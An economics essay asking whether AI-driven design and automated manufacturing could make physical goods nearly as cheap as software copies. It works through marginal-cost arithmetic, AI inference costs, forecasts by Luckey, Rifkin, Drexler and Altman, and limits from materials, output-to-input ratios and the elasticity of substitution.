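# Will AI-automated engineering make physical goods almost as cheap to copy as software?

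## Fixed costs, marginal costs and what "software-like" would mean

Writing a program may take a team of engineers years, but once it works, another copy costs almost nothing to make and deliver. Every additional car, house or computer chip needs more materials, energy, machine time and labour. Artificial intelligence (AI) that designs products, combined with machines that make them with little human work, might narrow this gap between software and physical goods, but people disagree about how far. Some expect physical goods to become nearly free. Others think the costs of materials, energy and factory capital will limit how cheap goods can get. A third group replies that automation would also reach mines, refineries and machine builders, and so lower those costs too. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different costs, so the terms need to be defined first.

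### The cost of one more unit

A fixed cost does not grow with the number of units a firm makes. Design is the obvious case: engineers draw a part once, whether the firm then sells ten of them or ten million. Tooling (the moulds, dies and fixtures for one particular part) and safety certification work the same way. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. OpenStax's *7.3 Costs in the Short Run*, a chapter of a free introductory textbook, defines it as the change in total cost divided by the change in output, and average cost as total cost divided by output. If every unit costs the same to make, average cost comes down to a short formula:

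average cost = *F*/*Q* + *c*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *Q* the number of units and *c* the marginal cost.

A hypothetical metal bracket costs $150,000 to design and $50,000 in tooling, and each bracket then costs $8 in materials, energy, labour and machine use. If AI did the design for nothing and everything else stayed the same, the tooling would still cost $50,000 and each bracket would still cost $8.

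| Brackets made | Average cost | Average cost with free design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,008 | $508 | 75% |
| 10,000 | $28 | $13 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | $8.20 | $8.05 | 2% |

Free design would make small batches much cheaper per unit but would barely change the cost of mass production. At 25,000 brackets, the fixed cost per unit equals the marginal cost of $8, and in larger runs the marginal cost is the larger part. If tooling were free too, the unit cost in every row of the table would fall to $8, but no lower. Brackets could therefore become nearly free only if the marginal cost fell far below $8.

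The formula treats the marginal cost *c* as constant, though real marginal costs usually rise as a firm pushes its equipment to the limit. In OpenStax's example of a barber shop, the extra haircuts from a second barber cost $3.33 each, while those from a sixth, squeezed in among the others, cost $20 each. Marginal costs also rise in a factory that tries to run day and night, because it leaves no time for maintenance. A constant *c* is a fair description of a plant working comfortably within its capacity.

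### Why a software copy is nearly free and an AI answer is not quite

The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian write in *Information Rules* that "information is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce." They call the fixed part "first-copy costs". Suppose a program costs $200,000 to write, the same as the bracket's design and tooling together, and one cent per copy to deliver. At a million copies, the average cost is 21 cents, including 20 cents of fixed cost. If AI wrote the program for nothing, the average cost would fall by 95%. Eliminating the bracket's design and tooling costs would cut its average cost by 2% at the same volume. The program's total delivery cost would reach the cost of writing it only at 20 million copies.

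An AI company has to compute each answer rather than hand out copies, even though its service looks like software to the user. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) explains that training a model is a one-time fixed cost, while inference, or running the trained model to answer a request, is a continuing marginal cost. Companies sell inference by the token, a fragment of a word. Each token takes processor time, memory bandwidth and energy, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) adds that the available hardware sets a hard limit on how many tokens a company can produce. Busier chips and bigger batches of requests lower the cost per token but do not eliminate it.

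Company accounts give a rough idea of how much inference costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025 and took in $6 billion. It puts OpenAI's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) at around 30%, compared with 60 to 80% for a typical software company. Free users accounted for 40 to 50% of the inference, so serving paying customers cost between a third and two-fifths of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) cites the stock-market prospectus of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which reported spending $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is about 15% of revenue, which implies a gross margin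 of about 85%, above the usual range for software.

The 15% depends on what Anthropic charges as well as what it spends, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's answers cost less to make than ordinary software costs to copy. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download and run, sells for about 87 cents per million output tokens. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks marginal cost probably makes up nearly all of that price, since any provider who charged much more would lose customers to a competitor with the same model.

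Errors are a recurring cost too, along with chips and power. *The Headless Firm* (2026) considers AI agents that sign contracts or settle payments for a firm. The marginal cost of each task includes both the computing and the expected loss from errors, which is the probability of an error times the loss it would cause. The paper calls this expected loss a permanent floor because the possible loss grows with the value of the deal. "Permanent" seems too strong to me for the expected loss as a share of what a client would pay, because that payment also grows with the value of the deal and the probability of an error can keep falling.

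### A month and a decade

Capital, meaning machines and buildings, is a fixed cost over a month but part of marginal cost over a decade. Suppose that $2 of the bracket's $8 pays for the use of a press. This month the firm has to pay for the press whether or not it runs. If the press would otherwise stand idle, one more bracket adds only $6 to the firm's costs, which is the short-run marginal cost. Over ten years, the press wears out, and a firm that wants to sell twice as many brackets has to buy a second one. Spending on presses then rises with the number of brackets, so the marginal cost is the full $8.

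Contracts can fix a cost, as machinery does. OpenStax gives the example of factory rent, which stays the same until the lease expires, however much the factory produces. Anthropic's computing contracts are similar. Its prospectus lists $630 billion of them, and according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 70% of that by value is non-cancellable. Anthropic owes the non-cancellable part whether or not it uses the capacity, so while the contracts run, an extra answer on a reserved chip with spare time adds almost nothing to its bill. When the contracts come up for renewal, Anthropic will decide how much capacity to sign for based on how many answers it expects to sell.

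The difference between the two measures can be very large. The research institute Epoch AI modelled a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment and put its full cost at about $8.5 billion a year. Most of this is capital. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The model converts the up-front sum into a yearly charge of about 24 cents for each dollar of servers and networking and 13 cents for each dollar of building, which covers both wear and the return investors require. Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the equipment running at 71% of capacity and cooling and other overheads adding 14% to its power use.

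If the data centre already exists and has spare capacity, another answer costs little more than the electricity it uses. If growing demand requires a new data centre, the cost of each answer also includes a share of the cost of building it, which makes each answer about fourteen times as expensive even though the technology is the same.

The long-run figure is also less certain, because it rests on a guess about how long the machines will stay useful. Epoch AI's $8.5 billion becomes $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. How busy the machines are matters even more. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a study of Nvidia's H100 chip in which a million output tokens cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how fully requests occupied the hardware. The chip is a fixed cost, so its cost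 per token, *F*/*Q*, falls as it produces more tokens.

According to the same paper, a company that has already recovered the cost of its machines can keep selling at its short-run marginal cost for as long as they run, and a newcomer who still has machines to pay for cannot match that price. A low price from an old plant is therefore poor evidence that new capacity is cheap.

Much of the argument over nearly free goods mixes short-run and long-run costs. If a finished robot factory has spare capacity, the next chair costs only the wood and electricity that go into it. Supplying chairs to a few billion more people would take more factories, and their cost has to be counted too. Both calculations are correct, but a claim about a whole economy of cheap goods is about the second case. "Marginal cost", used without qualification, should therefore include the wear and use of machines, and only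 "short-run marginal cost" should leave them out.

### Cost, price and resources

"Goods will get cheaper" can mean that their cost falls, that their price falls, or that making them uses fewer real resources. Any of these can happen without the others.

A firm's costs depend on how much of each input it uses and what it pays for it. If the price of steel halves because construction is in a slump, a steel bracket costs less to make but contains as much steel as before. A wage cut also lowers the bracket's cost, even though the same people work the same hours. The firm's costs are income to whoever supplies the inputs, so a fall in cost may only mean that a supplier earns less.

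Price also differs from average cost by the seller's margin, which can be very wide for software. Textbook competition pushes price towards marginal cost, but Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997) pointed out in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods* that this rule stops being sensible when a perfect copy costs almost nothing. *Bundling Information Goods* explains that a price of zero would let everyone who benefits from the product have it, but would leave the developer with no revenue to cover the cost of development. Programs with a marginal cost near zero therefore often sell at substantial prices, and physical goods with the same cost structure might too, at markups that would depend on their makers' market power.

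Even specialists conflate cost and price. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) repeats an estimate that the "dollar cost" of reaching a fixed score on an AI benchmark fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. The causes it lists include better chips, smaller models and more efficient software, which all reduce cost. It also lists open-source competition compressing margins, which lowers the price customers pay without making tokens cheaper to produce. We therefore can't tell from the estimate alone how much of the thousandfold fall in price came from lower costs.

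Total resource use can rise even as the amount used per unit falls. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each big drop in the cost of inference has expanded the market by more than the drop, so total energy use rises while energy per token falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in spending, where computing gets rapidly cheaper but usage grows even faster, so the total bill climbs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed it in Britain's use of coal. If brackets became very cheap, the world might well use more steel in total to make them.

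### A test

A good is software-like if its marginal cost is a negligible share of what the buyer would pay, so that nearly all the cost of supplying it is fixed. Marginal cost here means long-run marginal cost, which includes the cost of machines. A reasonable threshold for "negligible" is 5%, though there is no exact cutoff.

The test uses what a buyer would pay because the actual price can mislead. Competition has apparently pushed the price of DeepSeek's model down to about its marginal cost, and it would do so however little the tokens cost compared with their value to users. A monopoly can mislead in the opposite direction. If one firm controlled all brackets and charged $800 each, the $8 marginal cost would look trivial, but only compared with what the few most desperate customers would pay. The test therefore concerns ordinary buyers, including those who would buy only at a modest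 price. Software passes easily because even someone who values a program at a dollar values it at a hundred times the cent it costs to deliver.

AI services are closer to being software-like than most things, though their marginal cost is still noticeable. Anthropic's serving cost is at most about 15% of what its paying customers, taken together, would be willing to pay, because customers do not knowingly pay more than a service is worth to them. Most of its computing bill is also fixed. The $2.4 billion spent on serving customers is a little over a quarter of the half-year total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

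The bracket is software-like at one end of the table but not at the other. In a batch of 100, fixed costs make up more than 99% of the $2,008 cost per bracket, so a customer who would pay that much for a special part is already buying something with the cost structure of software. That bracket is software-like but very expensive, whereas mass-produced goods tend to be cheap without being software-like. In the run of a million, the marginal cost is $8, or 80% of the price if an ordinary buyer would pay $10. To pass at the 5% line, it would have to fall to 50 cents, which would have to cover the steel, power, labour and press. If the steel alone cost more than that, no improvement inside the bracket factory would be enough without cheaper steel. This would be true however high the bracket's output-to-input cost ratio (its finished cost divided by the cost of the materials bought to make it).

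## The case that physical goods will become nearly free

Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus and later Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, expects steel and nearly everything else to become that cheap. In a talk released in February 2026, he predicted that people alive today will be able to buy something like a Ford F-150 pickup truck for $1,000. The F-150 starts at nearly $40,000, according to Fortune's *Ford's new EV strategy includes $2 billion U.S. investment* (2025), so he is predicting a drop of about 97.5%. A truck that cost $1,000 to make would pass the 5% test for anyone willing to pay $20,000 for it.

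### From oats to pickup trucks

In *Palmer Luckey on Hardware, Building, and the Next Frontiers of Innovation* (The a16z Show, 2026), Luckey says an hour's work at the federal minimum wage buys enough oats to provide a week's calories, because machinery and pesticides have made farming so productive. Clothes, he says, are now so cheap that students with part-time jobs throw them away after one wearing. He thinks AI will bring the same level of automation to mining, materials processing and manufacturing. The cost of "extracting and transforming" what goes into a truck would then fall to near zero, and competition would push margins down. He also bets that people will be able to recycle a car with 90% efficiency at the end of a season and pick another at the mall.

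Oats are a fair example of how far automation can reduce the labour needed to make a product, though a farmer still needs land, fertiliser and fuel for each extra tonne. Clothing is a weaker example. Machines spin and weave the cloth, but people still do most of the sewing, often in countries with low wages, which is part of why clothes are cheap.

In the talk, Luckey also blames regulation for the high price of housing, though Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says AI will make hardware so cheap*, presents this as a claim about prices in general. Luckey says the components of a house are cheap, and that houses are expensive because of the work of turning those components into a house and because of regulation, especially laws against building houses in factories. His truck forecast rests instead on cheap extraction, cheap processing and thin margins. Car buyers have not seen these savings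 yet. Angelo reports that the average price of a vehicle in the United States hit a record $50,080 in 2025.

### Rifkin, Drexler and Altman

Other writers reached Luckey's conclusion before the current AI boom, by different routes. In *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*, the social theorist Jeremy Rifkin (2014) argued that firms win customers by adopting technology that lowers their marginal costs, and that this competition would eventually make many goods nearly free. He had in mind the Internet of Things, a network of sensors on machines, vehicles, warehouses and power lines, whose data would let people produce and deliver goods far more efficiently. In a newspaper article, *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014), Rifkin predicted that this change would reach much of economic life within two decades. His examples included solar power and hobbyists who 3D-print objects from recycled plastic, though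 this kind of printing has not spread as he hoped.

Rifkin's foundation defines marginal cost as the cost of additional units "if fixed costs are not counted", and his examples treat the equipment as already paid for, so his claim is about short-run marginal cost. An extra kilowatt-hour from an existing solar panel is nearly free, but a country that wants twice as much solar power has to buy about twice as many panels. The Atlantic Council's *Moving to Zero* makes the related objection that each additional BMW or iPhone uses as much raw material and energy as the last one. Rifkin's partial answer is sharing. If ten households share a car, each pays for a fraction of it, and the car spends less time parked. This lowers the cost of a journey without making cars cheaper to build.

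Starting from physics and chemistry, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2013) described atomically precise manufacturing in *Radical Abundance*. Molecular machinery would assemble products from simple chemicals, placing the atoms exactly as the design requires. In its review of the book, FEE, an American free-market foundation, compared making a car this way to copying a film onto a disc.

Unlike Rifkin, Drexler added up the cost of a unit. Most of the raw materials would be common and cost less than a dollar per kilogram. Products made this way would be much stronger for their weight, so far less material would do the same job, cutting the cost to about ten cents per "effective kilogram". Energy would bring the total to about twenty cents. Equipment would add almost nothing, and would stay affordable even if it ran only 1% of the time. By this estimate, replacing a two-tonne pickup would take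 about $400 of materials and energy.

Equipment is cheap in this account because it can make more of itself. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of an earlier book that Drexler co-wrote, assumes that this equipment costs a few dollars per kilogram and makes many thousands of kilograms of product before it wears out. The chapter concludes that such products could be as cheap as potatoes.

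The twenty cents is an estimate for a kind of factory that nobody has built and that may be far off. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler wrote that the chain of required developments remains long, though he expects AI to speed up the design work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed his claims, said it did not fully understand what many of his proposed applications meant or why they were significant.

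Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, so AI that does the work will make goods cheaper at each of those levels. His example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials they mine and refine on the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would be cheap because other robots had made them. He asks readers to imagine housing, food, clothing and everything else halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, the price of a $40,000 truck would fall to $1,000 in a little under eleven years.

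The example leaves out the price of land, though Altman openly expects companies and land to make up most of the value in the future economy and proposes to tax them. He does address the long-run cost that Rifkin leaves out. If robots make the next generation of robots, a firm that wants to double its output can buy the extra capacity cheaply too. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* extends the idea to humanoid robots. People would make the first million in the old way, and those robots could then run mines, trucks and factories to build more robots.

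### Machines that do one thing

In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler sets molecular machinery aside and asks what AI could do with more ordinary machines. He argues that humanoid robots are needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow for factory work. One robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and support. Humanoid robots may be useful in places built for people, but a factory can be designed around its machines.

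Factories already mass-produce goods by dividing the work into simple motions and giving each motion its own device. Drexler considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot would perform them one after another. In a line of 1,000 single-motion devices, each device would work on a different unit and then pass it along, so the line would finish a unit every time the devices completed one motion. If the devices moved as fast as the robot, the line would produce as much as 1,000 robots working in parallel.

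The devices would also be cheaper and faster than robots. Drexler supposes that each costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. If a robot costs $50,000 and takes one second per motion (both figures are hypothetical), the comparison looks like this:

| | 1,000 robots | 1,000 single-motion devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Units per hour | 3,600 | 36,000 |
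| Units per hour for each $1 million of equipment | 72 | 72,000 |

Each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, so the gain is a thousandfold, and it would be the same for a product with 50 motions. Both ratios are illustrative assumptions. If robots became cheap enough that a device cost a tenth as much as a robot, and the device worked only twice as fast, the gain would be twentyfold. The arithmetic also assumes that the line keeps running. If each device works 99.9% of the time and the whole line stops whenever any one of them fails, a line of 1,000 devices runs only about 37% of the time. Engineers can reduce this loss by using more reliable devices or keeping small stocks of parts between stages, at some extra cost.

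Factories don't use these productive lines for everything because somebody has to design each one, and it can then make only one product. In *The Platform*, Drexler mentions an assembly machine that makes more than 300 million units a year and can do nothing else. Suppose that the $500,000 line in the table costs $20 million to design. Design and equipment then come to about 7 cents per unit over 300 million units, but $68 per unit over 300,000. If AI reduced the cost of design to $200,000, they would come to $2.33 per unit for the smaller run.

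AI therefore matters to Drexler mainly as a designer of production machinery. Generative models would design the product, the specialised machines that make it and the parts of those machines to suit one another. Computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers would make the machine parts, and he says programming these tools is usually straightforward if the parts are of a kind they can make. Assembling the machines would still take human-like dexterity, but people could do this until robots can, because it happens once per machine rather than once per product. If demand grew enough, mass-producing the machines would become worthwhile too.

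Altman's general-purpose robots are useful for repairs, construction sites and short runs, while Drexler's lines of single-purpose devices are better for making the same hinge millions of times. The case for very cheap goods is stronger with both, because the robots could take over the occasional jobs that Drexler leaves to people.

### How cheaper engineering lowers marginal cost

In the earlier example, free design saved only 2% on a run of a million brackets, but only the cost of design changed. Engineers also decide how much steel a bracket contains, how many parts it has and how long it spends in the press. A better design can reduce all three, which lowers the marginal cost.

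Whether a firm pays for such an improvement depends on volume. If *E* is the cost of the engineering work, *s* the saving per unit and *Q* the number of units, the work pays when

*E* < *s* × *Q*

Suppose a redesign would cost $100,000 and cut the bracket's $8 marginal cost by 40 cents. It would pay for itself only above 250,000 brackets, so a firm making 10,000 wouldn't do it. If AI did the same work for $1,000, the threshold would fall to 2,500 brackets and that firm would go ahead. Lowering the fixed cost of engineering would therefore lower the marginal cost of the bracket. Across an economy, firms could improve millions of low-volume parts that have never been worth an engineer's time. A company that makes chess-playing robots told the BBC that AI-aided engineering cut the cost of its robot arm from around $40,000 to $1,000.

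The gain is likely to be smaller for products that sell in huge numbers, because their makers have already done the cost-cutting that was worth doing. A company that sells half a million trucks a year saves $500,000 a year for every dollar it cuts from the cost of a truck, so it already has good reason to look for very small savings. To cut costs much further, AI would have to find designs that good human teams miss, or try far more designs than those teams can afford to.

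Ford is attempting a large redesign without waiting for that. Entrepreneur's *Ford's Secret Team Is Building a $30,000 Electric Truck* describes a team that has worked on an electric pickup since 2022, removing thousands of feet of copper wiring and replacing the single assembly line with a branching one. The Autopian's *Ford Is Building A $30,000 Electric Pickup* reports that assembly could be up to 40% faster than for current vehicles at the same plant, or 15% faster once Ford uses some of the saved time for automation and for work it used to buy from suppliers. The target price is about a quarter below that of the cheapest F-150, though the new truck is also smaller. It would still have to fall by a factor of thirty to reach $1,000.

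### What the forecast requires

For a $40,000 truck to sell for $1,000, almost every part of its cost has to fall. If 3% of today's price went to something AI could not make cheaper, that part alone would be $1,200. Drexler's single-motion devices would reduce machine costs and some labour costs. In the bracket example, they might cut the $2 press charge to a fifth of a cent, but the other $6 would remain until something else reduced it.

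Materials and energy must also become very cheap, or the truck must use much less of them. A two-tonne truck at $1,000 costs 50 cents per kilogram, which has to cover the metal, glass, rubber and electronics, the energy and machines to shape them, delivery and the seller's margin. Drexler's twenty cents per effective kilogram would fit within that limit, but it depends on molecular machinery and much lighter products. His single-motion devices would stamp ordinary steel, so anyone who combines the thousandfold gain from one argument with the twenty cents from the other is assuming two different technologies. With ordinary materials, the forecast depends on something like Altman's automated mines and refineries continuing to lower costs even as demand for ore and power grows.

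Competition then has to force companies at every stage to pass the savings on. If truck makers compete but a single company controls an essential metal, that company can charge more for it and keep much of what the others save. Prices also have to cover development, as they do for software. In Prospect's interview *The Zero Marginal Cost Society*, Rifkin recalls that the economists Larry Summers and Brad DeLong raised this problem in 2001 and suggested temporary monopolies, which would keep prices above marginal cost. AI would ease the problem if it made development cheap too.

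Finally, governments must allow the cheap version. Luckey expects housing to become extremely cheap too, but he says regulation is one reason it has been expensive so far. Drexler's earlier book says basic goods can become inexpensive "unless we do something to keep them costly." Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* reports that Altman also expects AI to be "massively deflationary" except where policy prevents it, as with house building in San Francisco. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the forecast harder to test, because its supporters can blame policy whenever a price fails to fall. A fair test would use goods that face few policy barriers.

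Luckey's own business has run into both regulation and ordinary production costs. He says Anduril's small attack drone would cost about $2,000, against $900 for a Ukrainian one, largely because American rules bar Chinese components from its weapons. He also says he cannot match Eastern European manufacturers on the price of artillery shells "no matter how smart I think about it", and that automating everything requires enough scale. He wants the American government to promise a large order to the first company that builds a privately financed shell factory and meets a set price and volume.

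## The case that materials, energy and capital keep a floor under cost

People who doubt that goods will become nearly free point to costs that would remain even if the work inside the factory cost nothing. If Palmer Luckey completely automated a shell factory, for example, he would still have to buy steel and explosives for every shell. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics and used to work at the homebuilding company Katerra, shows how large these costs are in *Where Are the Economies of Scale in Homebuilding?* (2026) by comparing the output-to-input cost ratios of several products. Elon Musk calls this ratio the "idiot index".

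### What remains when the work is free

Gasoline has one of the lowest ratios. Between 2014 and 2019, crude oil cost about $50 to $70 a barrel, and wholesale gasoline on the US Gulf Coast usually sold for about $15 a barrel more, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.3. A refinery costs billions of dollars, but it processes so much oil that the cost per barrel is small. For cars, Potter uses a study of BMW's electric i3 by the consultancy Munro & Associates. The motor alone has almost 5,000 parts and takes almost 30,000 assembly steps, yet the ratio averages only about 1.8 across the parts of the car. The construction cost of a typical American house is half labour and half materials, so its ratio is about 2.

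These ratios set a limit on what automation can save at one stage of production. If *R* is the ratio, the inputs make up 1/*R* of the finished cost. Suppose that AI and robots turned the inputs into the product for nothing, with no charge for labour, machines or the energy they use, while the price and quantity of the inputs stayed the same. The saving would be

1 − 1/*R*

| Product | Output-to-input ratio | Largest possible saving |
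|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 1.2 to 1.3 | 17 to 23% |
| Parts of the BMW i3 | 1.8 | 44% |
| American house, without land | 2 | 50% |
| $40,000 truck that could fall to $1,000 | 40 | 97.5% |

No carmaker has a ratio near 40. If a $40,000 pickup has the same ratio as the i3, and we treat its whole price as production cost, its inputs cost about $22,000. If turning those inputs into a truck cost nothing, the truck would still cost about $22,000, and the inputs would have to become more than 95% cheaper for it to reach $1,000.

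The $22,000 includes purchased parts as well as raw materials. Potter notes that he counts purchased components as inputs in some of his examples, whereas Musk counts only raw materials. Many of the parts a carmaker buys have already been shaped by its suppliers' workers and machines, so automation at the suppliers could lower that bill too. The 44% is therefore a limit for the carmaker alone, assuming the prices of everything it buys stay fixed.

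Potter uses the ratio to explain why large homebuilders have so little advantage over small ones. Nobility Homes, which shipped 391 factory-built houses in 2025, had a gross margin of 32%, while Cavco, which makes about 20,000 a year, had a gross margin of 23%. Automated machinery can save only on the half of the cost that isn't materials, and it has to cost less than a few workers with hand tools. Katerra's executives complained that their business, with all its equipment, could hardly compete with "Bubba and his truck".

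Capable robots could weaken this part of Potter's argument. A builder could send them to a site as it now sends a crew, without needing a factory or a huge volume of orders. But the robots would still need lumber, drywall and concrete. Potter describes a buying group that saves its members about $9,500 per house, or around 6% of the cost of materials in an average new home. That implies the materials cost almost $160,000. Even if the robots worked for free, the buyer would still have to pay for the materials and the land.

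The cost of some products could fall much further. Potter names nuclear power plants as a kind of construction with a very high ratio, and Musk reportedly concluded that he could undercut the established rocket makers because rockets had a high ratio. A product with a ratio of 10 could become 90% cheaper without any change in its inputs. Very cheap manufacturing would therefore reduce costs most for complicated things that companies now make slowly in small numbers, and least for bulk goods like gasoline.

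### Weak links

Potter's limit assumes a fixed recipe, in which a truck needs the same amount of steel however cheap everything else becomes. Manufacturers can change the recipe, for example by using cheap engineering to design thinner panels and lighter frames, so the size of the floor depends on how well cheap inputs can replace expensive ones.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how readily firms replace one input with another. If the price of design falls by 1% relative to steel, firms raise the ratio of design to steel by σ percent. If σ is zero, the ratio stays fixed. If σ is between zero and one, firms change the ratio somewhat but still need some of every input.

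The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of the whole economy on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat production as a set of complementary tasks, each of which people or machines can do. In simplified form, output *Y* depends on the output of the separate tasks, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

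With two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 100 units brings the total to 1.96, and as the first task's output grows without limit, the total approaches 2, the output of the other task. However many tasks there are, total output can't exceed the output of the task that produces the least.

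Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells the usual example, the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded because the rubber seals in its boosters, called O-rings, turned brittle in record cold and leaked, and better engines or computers would not have prevented that.

### How far one free input lowers cost

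The same kind of production function gives a formula for unit cost. If *pᵢ* is the price of input *i* and *aᵢ* is a constant for how much the recipe depends on it, the unit cost *c* satisfies

*c*^(1−σ) = *a*₁*p*₁^(1−σ) + *a*₂*p*₂^(1−σ) + …

Each term's share of the right-hand side equals that input's share of total cost. When an input with cost share *s* becomes free, and σ is below one, its term drops to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value, so

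new unit cost / old unit cost = (1 − *s*)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of cost that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 35% |
| 44% (making i3 parts) | 56% | 43% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 50% (building a house) | 50% | 37% | 25% | 0.1% |

The table gives the new cost as a percentage of the old. Potter's limits appear in the column for σ near zero. As σ approaches one, the new cost falls to zero in every row, because the free input can then replace almost all of the other inputs. Anyone who expects free labour and design to make trucks nearly free, while steel stays at its present price, is assuming an elasticity close to one.

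For the $40,000 truck to reach $1,000 this way, the elasticity would have to be about 0.84. The whole $1,000 would go to inputs, and it would buy less than 5% of those in the truck now. With the same mix of materials, a two-tonne pickup would have to shrink to about 90 kilograms. An elasticity of 0.3 is much easier to believe because it would mean using 22% less material, but the truck would still cost about $17,000.

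Jones and Tonetti get smaller gains when they ask what would happen to the whole economy if AI made some tasks infinitely productive. In their formula, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, that gain is 1/(1 − *s*). The cost formula implies a larger gain at the same elasticity, because if unit cost falls to (1 − *s*)² times its original level, the same budget buys 1/(1 − *s*)² times as much.

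The results differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people and machines that used to do the newly automated work produce nothing else. In the cost formula, the money saved is spent on more of the remaining inputs, which raises output by another factor of 1/(1 − *s*). This formula suits a single factory, which can use its savings on design to buy more steel. For a whole country, the answer depends on whether the people whose work AI takes over can do the jobs that remain.

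Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones (2026) told a Stanford audience in May that an infinite amount of it would make the country about 2% richer, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between software and everything else. The March version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* uses 0.3, which lowers the gain to just under 1%. If programmers and their equipment moved into other work and were equally productive there, the gain would be about 4% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3% at 0.3.

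This assumption matters more when AI takes over more of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by a little under a fifth. If all the displaced workers moved to other jobs at no loss, it would rise by 78%. The true figure would probably lie between the two, since an accountant can learn to wire houses but would take a while to become good at it.

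Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, where replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double output, so the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can observe directly.

There is decent evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis of many earlier studies that puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.3, and recent estimates that range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these are upper limits on σ, because they include machines replacing people as well as substitution between tasks. Spending on computers also supports this. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that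 pays for computers and other information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their income on it as its price fell.

These estimates cover whole industries or economies, so they don't measure how far design can replace steel in a pickup. Carmakers can also replace steel with aluminium or plastic, which may be easier than replacing metal with design. The elasticity for any one product could be well above or below 0.3, but it would have to be extraordinarily high to make a truck nearly free while the prices of its materials stayed the same.

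### What seventy years of automation added

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They took figures on output, labour and capital from American government accounts, covering private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over almost the same period, and four narrower industries from 1987 to 2017. They wanted to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't account for.

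The accounts do not record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool first listed 100 or more essential tasks for an industry. People could in principle do all of these tasks, and most had existed since at least 1950. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement".

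They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They also estimated that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth over the next 73 years if it had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, even with the machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the growth therefore came from moving more tasks to machines. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much, because the tasks that people still do limit overall productivity.

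The 87% depends heavily on the inputs to the calculation. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with 0.5 it rises to 134%, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their advantage over people would nearly disappear, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. They also lowered their estimate of the machines' advantage between drafts, from 5 percentage points or more in January to at least 3 across all the industries they studied by March. The evidence that automation drove much of past growth is reasonable, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

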